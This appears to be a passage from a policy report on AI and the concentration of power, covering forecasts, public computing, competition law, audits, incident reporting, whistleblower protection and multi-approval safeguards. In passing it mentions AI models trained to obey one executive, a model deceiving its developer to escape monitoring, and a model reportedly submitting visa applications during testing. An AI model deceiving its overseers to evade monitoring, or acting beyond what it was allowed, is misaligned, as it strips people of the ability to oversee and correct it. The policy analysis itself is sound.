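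That would undermine both parts of the argument for government control. If the company kept its best model to itself, officials might not see how powerful it had become. If the company sold the model to the government but had trained it to obey the chief executive, the company would control the government's means of stopping it. Cotra gives no probability for any of this and says it depends heavily on how fast AI improves. A reader called Linch commented on the essay that governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and that this would also concentrate power.

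*New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* reports that some people who work on the problem worry mainly about the head of an AI company, and others about a head of state. The difference matters for policy because, on the Forethought figures, stronger government oversight that halved the 8 per cent risk from company heads would do more harm than good if it raised the risk from heads of government by more than four percentage points.

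### What the two conditions do to the estimate

Anyone who quotes the 23 per cent without its conditions is overstating it. To get an overall probability, one has to multiply it by the chance that both conditions hold:

P(fewer than 25 people in control) = P(superintelligence) × P(people can control it, if it arrives) × 0.23 + the risk in all other cases

The table leaves out the last term and uses invented probabilities for the conditions.

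| Superintelligence this century | People can control it | Fewer than 25 people in control |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 4% |

In the middle row, the probability of the routes through company leaders alone falls from 8 to under 4 per cent. The 55 per cent of futures where a condition fails add some probability back. A 2 per cent chance of tiny groups taking control in those futures would raise the total by about one percentage point.

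A smaller result does not necessarily mean a better outcome, because many of the futures the calculation excludes are ones in which nobody can control a superintelligence, and some of those would be worse. The calculation also implies that making AI easier to control can increase the risk of a few people taking power, since only an obedient AI is useful to a would-be ruler. If the chance of controlling AI in the middle row rose from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control would rise from 10 to about 17 per cent.

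Informed people disagree about the conditions as well. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He presumably thinks it is very likely to arrive this century. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. This second estimate does not translate directly into the table, since several approaches might work together and he hopes that AI systems will help find a solution.

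### Forecasts that nobody can score

The essay *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a much higher probability, over 50 per cent, to stable autocracy as the default outcome of the present course. It argues that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure will all respond too slowly as AI displaces workers, and includes a simulation in which the chance to intervene ends around 2027. Its author expects parts of the essay to be wrong. A stable autocracy could have thousands of people near the top, so this estimate and the 23 per cent do not measure the same thing, but the gap between them is a fair indication of how unsettled opinion is.

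Nobody can test forecasts of a permanent loss of control by nearly all of humanity the way weather forecasters test theirs, by checking that it rains on about 23 of every 100 days to which they give a 23 per cent chance of rain. If the loss has not happened by 2100, the evidence will only slightly favour someone who said 5 per cent over someone who said 23 per cent. The first gave no such loss a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.77, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.

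The Delphi researchers cite findings that superforecasters, people who have predicted other events unusually well, often assign much lower probabilities to extreme outcomes than specialists do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but they counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, so the comparison is loose. People who forecast elections and wars well may not do as well with a technology that changes this fast.

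Experts read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If n people's errors have an average correlation of r, their average estimate is about as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred experts are about as reliable as nine independent ones. The margins of error in the Delphi results show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, and they would be just as narrow if the whole field had overlooked something.

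The reasons behind the forecasts are easier to check than the forecasts themselves. Records show, or could show, how long a company uses its most capable model before any official examines it, and whether an official who objected could make the company wait. If officials usually examine models months after companies start using them and can't make companies wait, governments are much less able to stop a company than is assumed in the 8 per cent figure.

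## Proposed economic measures: public computing, competition law and sharing the gains

The experts in the Delphi survey expected practical efforts to reduce the risk from centralised power, but did not say which ones. Many proposals concern money and ownership. Governments could build their own computing capacity, restrain the companies that own most of the existing capacity, or give the public a larger share of the income from AI.

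### Public computers

A public computing programme buys or borrows AI chips and lets researchers and small firms use them free or cheaply. The American version, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), mostly matches researchers with capacity that government agencies, universities and companies contribute. The pilot began in January 2024 and has connected about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). Their projects include planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer and studying security problems in models that write code (NSF, *NAIRR at 2 years*).

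In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began turning the pilot into a lasting programme, with $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego. A month earlier it had announced a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). A Senate bill, S.4441, would write NAIRR into law, according to the legislation tracker Congress Docket. That would make it harder for a future administration to drop NAIRR.

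At the rate Epoch AI projects for 2026, the hyperscalers will spend $135 million about every hour and a half. This comparison slightly understates NAIRR's resources, because its partners contribute much of the hardware.

European governments have bought their own machines. The table compares some of these machines with the roughly five million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Google.

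| Public system | AI chips | Share of Google's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol (Britain's AI Research Resource) | 5,448 | 0.1% |
| Alps, Lugano | about 10,800 | 0.2% |
| JUPITER, Jülich (an EU "AI factory") | about 24,000 | 0.5% |
| One planned EU "gigafactory" | about 100,000 | 2% |

The three existing machines use Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100, so each chip counts as about one H100. Dividing Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips by Google's 5,000,000 gives 0.0011, or about one for every 920. The European Commission proposed four or five gigafactories in 2025. These would probably use newer chips, so the table understates their share. By the table's count, even five gigafactories together would have only a tenth of the capacity Google had before any of them were built.

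Britain has promised to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. If Google's computing capacity doubled every year, it would also grow twentyfold in a little over four years, and the size of the British resource relative to Google's would hardly change.

### Enough to study a model

An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four can run the model comfortably, and Isambard-AI could run more than 1,300 copies at once. The largest open models need a few dozen chips per copy, which a public system can still easily supply. Public computers are therefore large enough for outsiders to study and test open models. Testing closed models properly requires the developer's cooperation, however many chips the tester has.

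Training a model takes far more computing. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the larger version of their public model, Apertus, on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, Isambard-AI could complete this training run in about 33 days. Google's whole fleet would need less than an hour if it could all work on one job. A training run a hundred times larger would take Isambard-AI about nine years.

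Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out in September 2025. But its makers published the training data and methods as well as the weights, which few developers do. Researchers can search the data for test questions if they suspect the model did well on a test because it had already seen them. A hospital can also run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records abroad.

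Under the chokepoint theory, a public computing system weakens a private supplier only if the supplier's customers can switch to it. A system with a thousandth of Google's chips is often large enough for a university department to switch to, but it is too small for a large AI developer.

A department also needs people to keep the machines running. The director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) says that fewer than 3.5 per cent of California's colleges can afford the staff to run their own AI hardware. The centre helps run a shared system, CENIC AIR, with hardware on more than 20 campuses. Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some colleges are building alternatives to ChatGPT, and that the University of California and the community colleges are discussing expanding them. They still use commercial providers too,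 but a college with a working alternative is in a better position to bargain over price.

### Who decides, and who benefits

California also plans a public cloud called CalCompute, under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The bill, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, requires a 14-member consortium to propose by 1 January 2027 how the cloud would choose its users and projects. The governor's Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight of the members, and leaders of the legislature appoint the other six, who represent labour and public-interest groups. The consortium dissolves after making its proposal, so these groups have no guaranteed say in who gets access.

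None of this takes effect until the legislature provides money. Meanwhile, campaigners have asked for donations to write the report themselves, in Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding*. An interested company could fairly easily influence a public institution that depends on unpaid members and donated research. California has found it simpler to buy from existing suppliers. In July 2026, the governor announced half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for state agencies, StateScoop reported.

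Whoever allocates public computing can favour the government of the day. NAIRR's new centre is explicitly aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme for AI in science, according to Bruch. The NSF's acting head describes the agency's part in the mission as advancing the administration's AI priorities (Stone, in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*). There is no report of anyone losing access for political reasons, but a study of errors in federal benefit software could easily be given low priority. Published criteria, reviewers with fixed terms and several independent operators would make such favouritism harder. The European machines have some protection because they are in different countries, so no single government can shut out every researcher.

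Another objection is that public programmes enrich the companies they are meant to balance. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are among NAIRR's partners, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to gain from AI because it increases demand for their cloud services. Spending on today's research machines is too small to matter to Nvidia, but 500,000 chips for five gigafactories would cost $15 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, and most of that would probably go to one American company. For NAIRR, the greater risk is dependence, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a partner's model may need that partner's chips for the next project.

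Wider access might also help people who want to do harm. A programme that reviews named researchers' proposals adds little to this danger, since attackers can already use open-weight models. The danger would be much greater if a gigafactory trained a frontier model and published its weights, because nobody could take them back.

### Competition law

Competition law forbids companies to collude or abuse a dominant position, and lets authorities block mergers. In AI, its most obvious target is deals in which a cloud company invests in a developer that then buys computing from it. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined these deals in a January 2025 report. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* draws on that report to argue that the deals tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. It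 calls for regulators to make the companies unwind the deals.

Recent cases suggest that this would be slow. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC sued in 2020 and lost in November 2025, when a judge ruled that the company, now called Meta, was not a monopoly. The Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* takes the ruling as a sign that acquisitions are hard to challenge long after they are complete. The government did win its case against Google over internet search, but the judge declined to make Google sell its browser. Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google Decision Demonstrates Need to Overhaul Competition Policy for AI Era*, conclude that antitrust rules designed for a fairly static industrial economy are inadequate and that Congress must write new ones. AI Now Institute's *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* criticizes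 European regulators for mostly replying that they are monitoring the problem.

Some economists think the worry about concentration is misplaced. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) calls the story that a few dominant firms stifle innovation "mostly wrong". This view has some support in the market for AI models, where prices are falling fast and several developers are close to the frontier. It has less support in cloud computing, where providers compete with their own customers. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that whoever controls the infrastructure will decide whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build future applications.

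Antitrust spreads power when it works, but it also gives power to whoever chooses the cases. An administration that can drop a suit against a friendly company and pursue one against a critic has considerable leverage over both.

### Chokepoints abroad

The most concentrated parts of the supply chain are largely outside the reach of American competition law. ASML, which has a monopoly on advanced lithography, is a Dutch company, and holding a monopoly is legal if a company won it with a better product. State control is a further obstacle. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and a court awarded them about $147 million in 2013. The makers argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. After eight years of appeals, a court dismissed the case out of deference to China's sovereignty.

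Akimitsu concludes that governments can contest these chokepoints only with export controls and industrial policy. Export controls can deny an adversary something, but creating a second supplier takes industrial policy, through subsidies, guaranteed purchases or public investment. In 2025, the Pentagon guaranteed the American rare-earth company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years so that Chinese producers could not drive it out of business by undercutting it. If the market price falls below the minimum, the government pays the difference.

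A second supplier can be valuable even if it is small. In October 2025 the United States announced support for an Australian plant that would make about 100 tonnes of gallium a year. China would still produce nearly nine-tenths of the world's supply, but American factories use far less than 100 tonnes a year, so they could keep working through a Chinese export ban. Akimitsu cites research which found that when a natural disaster hit a supplier, its customers lost the most if its product was hard to replace.

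The drawback of this security is that officials decide which companies get help. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel. A government that owns part of a company may be reluctant to regulate it strictly, or may press its other suppliers to buy from that company.

### The railway comparison

The United States may spend a larger share of GDP on data centres than it did on railways during the railway boom. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that data centre spending will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. Railway spending was 2.24 per cent a year between 1870 and 1890. Zuckerman worries about the political effects, because the railway era's concentrated wealth also bought politicians, and reforms such as the secret ballot came decades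 later.

Investors in railways, electricity and telecommunications lost fortunes, but farmers, factories and web companies kept most of the gains from using the infrastructure. Kshirsagar gives three reasons in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Railways charged by weight and distance, whatever the crop was worth. They could not see which farms were most profitable, and regulators stopped them from extending their power into their customers' businesses. An AI cloud company, by contrast, faces no limit on its rates, can tell from usage which customers' products are succeeding, and often sells competing products.

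Each difference suggests a rule. A regulator could require cloud companies to publish reasonable prices and offer all customers equal terms, forbid them to use customers' data to design rival products, or bar them from selling both computing and AI models. Congress imposed a rule like the last one in 1906, when it banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

Utility regulation has a mixed record, though. The first federal railway law dates from 1887, but Kshirsagar notes that effective limits came nearly two decades later. The agency that enforced them later protected established firms. From 1935 until Congress loosened the rules in 1980, a new interstate trucking company needed the agency's permission to operate, and incumbents could object. A licence to sell AI models could easily become a similar barrier. Rey and Tirole showed that price caps also give the owner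 of a bottleneck a reason to offer rivals worse access. For now, equal access and limits on using customers' data seem more useful than caps, because AI prices are already falling quickly.

An AI crash would not necessarily break up the large companies. After the railway panic of 1873, the industry consolidated until seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant AI firms could absorb their rivals in the same way unless regulators act first. Kshirsagar thinks AI could be worse than railways, because tracks last for decades but AI chips become obsolete in one to three years. Newcomers could not do much with bankrupt companies' old chips, and only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could afford to keep buying new ones.

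Kshirsagar's estimate of chip life may be too short. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, which already had 200,000 chips by March 2025. But that was during a shortage, and old chips would be worth much less in a crash. The buildings and grid connections would last far longer. New connections take so long to get that a bankrupt data centre's electricity supply might be worth more than its chips. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare to refuse rescues. But if they do nothing else, the richest companies will buy these sites. A government that wanted public computing could buy some of them cheaply if it had the money and legal authority ready before the crash.

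### Bargaining over information

AI companies also depend on what other people write, photograph and discover. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that these people can earn a sustainable return only by negotiating together. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Journalists and scientists used to be protected partly because it was hard to extract the value from their work, but AI makes this easy. Most of the gains then go to whoever has the capital to exploit information on a large scale.

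Suppose a million writers' work is worth $1 billion to a developer, but the model would be just as good without any one writer's work. A writer who negotiates alone would be paid almost nothing, because the developer would lose almost nothing if that writer refused. If all the writers negotiate together, they can threaten to withhold the whole $1 billion. Vincent and colleagues want trusted organisations to do this bargaining, which would cover payment, how companies may use the information, and what they must report.

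In the United States, such an organisation might break antitrust law, because independent writers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore propose a "safe harbour", a rule that protects these groups from prosecution. They also want researchers to improve methods for estimating how much a piece of data contributes to a model, so that both sides know what they are bargaining over. They doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, given AI companies' political influence. They also consider open models insufficient, because profiting from one still takes capital.

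Their proposal is untested, but some recent disputes bear on it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Acting together evidently helped the authors, but their leverage came from the piracy, because the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. In Canada, a 2023 law required large platforms to bargain with news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on its platforms. A threat to withhold a product works only if the buyer needs it, and AI companies already have copies of most older work. Groups that supply new information, such as daily news or laboratory measurements, are therefore in a stronger position than novelists.

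Licence fees could also strengthen the largest developers, which can afford them most easily, much as Europe's privacy law briefly helped Google. Lower fees for small developers would reduce this risk. The bargaining organisations would also become powerful, which Vincent and colleagues accept because they want several durable centres of power in the market. Members would still need a way to vote out leaders who served them badly.

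### Sharing the profits

A public wealth fund invests on behalf of a population and spends the returns or pays them out. Norway's oil fund, for example, owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including shares in the hyperscalers. A fund for AI could buy shares, receive them as a tax, or collect money under a "windfall clause", in which a developer promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise would fall due when the company was most powerful, so it would be worth little unless a court could enforce it.

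Suppose an American fund owned 5 per cent of AI companies worth $15 trillion in total. If it paid out 4 per cent of its $750 billion each year, each of 340 million people would receive about $88 a year. Paying everyone $10,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund of $85 trillion, more than twice the country's annual GDP. A fund could therefore replace wages only if AI made the economy vastly richer or the public owned a very large part of it. Public ownership on that scale would also give the government great power over AI companies, unless independent managers cast the fund's votes or the fund held non-voting shares.

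Small payments can be worth having, but people have to be able to rely on them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the dividend's funding, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the dividend depended on the yearly budget like any other spending. Alaskans could at least vote against the politicians responsible, and the state still needed them as workers. If AI did most of the work, citizens would have only their votes and the courts to protect the payment. Shares held in each person's own name would be harder to take away, because a government would have to confiscate property instead of cutting a budget. But poorer people might soon sell their shares, and if the buyers were mostly rich, ownership would become concentrated again.

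## Proposed institutions: audits, incident reports, whistleblowing and redress

Public computers and wealth funds would give people more resources, but neither would have stopped Robodebt, since officials knew what was wrong with it and carried on. To stop a harm like that, someone has to find it and report it to a person with the power to act, and that person then has to act. The victims also need redress. Several governments have recently made rules for some of these steps, mostly aimed at the companies that train the most capable models.

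### Who chooses the auditor

The strictest American rules on finding problems are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times as many as the Swiss public model Apertus needed. The heaviest duties apply to developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, they must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are following it. Advocates also wanted audits in the earlier California and New York laws, but the provision was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

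The developer picks the auditor and pays the fee. The Act forbids them to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes its auditor can hire a different one the following year, as plants in Gujarat could. The Act also doesn't clearly stop an auditor from selling the developer advice on how to pass.

Even a fearless auditor can only check whether a developer kept the promises it chose to write. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a nerve agent, and another promises to "take appropriate steps" if it finds that a model could do so. The second company will pass its audit more easily, although its promise protects the public much less.

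The auditor, whom the developer hires, is the only outsider guaranteed access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request the report, but the Act grants them access only "with redactions".

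The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it a self-regulatory framework. The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, but there is no date for finishing an audit. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an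 independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The accord also leaves open who may carry out an audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both writers sell audits and would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but Gujarat's underpriced audits suggest that the warning about undercutting deserves some weight.

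*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to make auditors more independent. Governments could select them, the law could make them liable for false assurances, or regulators could ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Lam and colleagues work for an audit firm, and their own proposal lets the audited company pay the auditor as long as there are rigorous safeguards.

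Auditors are most independent of the company when the government selects them, but an administration could send a hostile auditor to a critic and a friendly one to an ally. A lottery among accredited firms would avoid this. Illinois could fund the audits fairly easily, because the Act already makes large developers cover the cost of administering it, and the legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge. The shortage of qualified firms is a bigger difficulty.

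### Fifteen days or seventy-two hours

An annual audit is too slow for an accident, so the new laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

| Place | Deadline for a serious incident | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2027 |
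| European Union | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York deadline and puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In Illinois, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. It must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's definitions closely follow those in California and New York, so any gap in them is likely to exist in all three states.

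Illinois counts the reporting deadline from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This is sensible, since a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but it gives companies that investigate slowly more time to report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice accept fixed deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Theft of model weights counts as a security breach even if nobody is hurt. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must report incidents but isn't bound by those deadlines. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare,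 which address harms closer to those that worried Roewer-Despres and Berscheid. Those rules were due to begin in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

The federal government is building its own reporting system. In October 2026, the administration's AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force was responding to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. Nobody seems to have been hurt, so the Illinois law would probably not have required a report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new system should give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

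Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the reporting system. His department buys AI from these companies, and earlier in the year it declared one of them a supply-chain risk. A company might hesitate to report a failure to a customer with that much power over it. Aviation solved a similar problem in 1976 by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which can't fine them or suspend their licences, rather than to the regulator that has those powers. An AI version would also need a neutral recipient, and it would have to limit protection from punishment to honest mistakes so that companies couldn't escape penalties for recklessness by reporting it.

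Confidentiality encourages incident reporting, but it also limits who can use the reports. Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law, and from January 2029 the public will get only a yearly summary with names removed. A journalist who suspected that one developer had had three similar accidents could not use the summary to check. The regulator could still see the pattern, which, judging by data-breach laws, is probably the main benefit of reporting.

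### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the first to know about a hidden fault. The Illinois Act forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must show the disclosures to their directors every quarter, except that a director accused of wrongdoing doesn't see the accusation.

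However, the Act defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant or data-centre technician who came across evidence would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Act also limits who may receive a protected disclosure to a list that includes the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority and a manager, but not journalists or outside researchers.

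A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why the list of recipients matters. The company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

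Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if every dismissal was fair, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke will tend to avoid saying anything that might break it.

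A court could find out more by ordering the company to produce its records. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. But its list of protected recipients is almost the same as Illinois's, so talking to an outside evaluator might not be protected. European law is more generous, and lets an employee go to the press if the authorities fail to act within a few months or the public is in imminent danger. It also requires an employer that dismisses someone who has made a protected report to prove that it had another reason. Legislators could close the American gap fairly easily by adding accredited auditors and evaluators to the list of recipients.

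### What a regulator can do with a report

In Illinois, reports go to the state's emergency management agency, which must review those from developers. The Act gives the agency no power to order a repair or take a model off the market. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and for the largest companies it is trivial.

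The governor appoints the head of the agency, but voters elect the attorney general separately, so a governor who wanted to protect a company couldn't call off a lawsuit. However, nobody else can sue for these penalties if the attorney general chooses not to.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make it restrict or withdraw a model. These powers could stop a serious harm quickly. They also give one institution a lot of discretion, although a company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

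American federal officials have a good deal of informal power over frontier models but almost no formal power. An order of June 2026 gave national security agencies early access to some new models for up to 30 days, but only if the developers agree. It gave the agencies no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The head of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the order but warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework behind these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

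The coalition was right to worry about secrecy. A company that refuses a voluntary request may still fear losing government contracts, as Anthropic did, and it has almost no way to appeal against an official's displeasure, as it could against a fine. Although companies usually find informal oversight more comfortable, it may therefore concentrate more power in the executive than a strict law with published criteria would.

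### More than one signature

Regulating companies does little to stop a government from misusing AI. The Illinois Act's definition of catastrophe excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so the Act offers little protection in the scenario Hadshar fears, where a military trains its AI systems to obey one official instead of the law.

One remedy is to require several people to approve the gravest uses of AI, such as lethal force or the surveillance of political opponents. If the number of approvals required is sensible, this need not block legitimate orders. Suppose, for illustration, that each official independently approves an unlawful order 30 per cent of the time and a lawful one 95 per cent of the time. A panel of such officials can then stop most unlawful orders while letting most lawful ones through, and the same is true for many other figures.

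| Approvals needed | Unlawful orders that go through | Lawful orders that go through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 official, acting alone | 30% | 95% |
| 3 out of 5 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 4 out of 5 | 3% | 98% |
| 5 out of 5 | 0.2% | 77% |

Requiring approval from four of five officials stops far more unlawful orders than requiring it from one, and blocks fewer lawful orders. Requiring all five to approve would prevent even more abuse, but it would let any one official block almost any order, which would tempt a commander to bypass the rule.

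The calculation fails if the five officials think alike, or if they all owe their jobs to the person giving the order. A 2023 Pentagon directive required three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The president nominates all three, subject to Senate confirmation, and the deputy secretary could waive the requirement in urgent cases. The directive also applied to types of weapon, so a commander did not need the officials' approval for a particular strike. A stronger rule would require approval from people in different institutions, perhaps a military lawyer, an inspector general and an opposition legislator.

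Even then, the officials need secure jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. Gathering four signatures also takes too long when a missile is in the air, so for defensive weapons the officials would have to approve in advance the conditions under which a system may fire.

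### Getting a decision undone

Victims have fewer rights under the new laws than companies or employees do. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York both expressly rule out private lawsuits under their AI safety laws. Someone in Illinois can still sue for negligence, because the state's law preserves existing remedies. A published audit might help to prove the case, but few individuals can afford to sue a frontier developer.

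Liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but both effects depend on how many victims can bring a claim. Suppose a software company could spend $1 million to fix a fault that would otherwise cost benefit claimants $10 million. If one victim in twenty sues successfully, the company can expect to pay $500,000, which is less than the cost of the repair. If better legal aid raises this to one in five, the expected bill is $2 million, so the company would save money by fixing the fault, and the repair would protect all the claimants, including those who never see a lawyer.

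Since 1996, the US Congress has barred legal aid lawyers at organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation from bringing class actions. They can win back one claimant's benefits but can't use the same case to help others affected by the same error. Lifting the ban would cost little and address a weakness that both Robodebt and the Dutch scandal exposed.

The other obstacle is proof. New European product liability rules cover software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. In the British sub-postmasters' cases, by contrast, courts presumed that the Horizon software worked. But the European rules only compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't help a person whose loss is purely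 financial, such as someone who wrongly loses a job or a benefit.

For those losses, an appeal is usually quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. A useful appeal gives the person written reasons, a reviewer who can change the result, and payments that continue until the decision. The agency should also have to search its files for the same mistake whenever an appeal succeeds. After a bad error, that search would be expensive, so agencies would resist it.

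Liability also does little to deter a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed everything a company owns, because the company can't pay more than that. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, since insurers would have money at stake and therefore a reason to inspect. But it would favour large developers, which can bargain for lower premiums.

### A test for affected communities

All these institutions leave decisions to officials, auditors and lawyers. *Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration* (Roewer-Despres and Berscheid, 2020) proposes that the people whom an AI system targets take part from the beginning. It borrows the idea from continuous integration, in which programmers merge their work every day or so because small conflicts are easier to fix than a month's worth. People affected by a system would help decide what it should do, comment while developers build it, and stay involved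 until it is switched off. The paper calls these people "subjects" because developers who release a poorly tested system are in effect experimenting on them.

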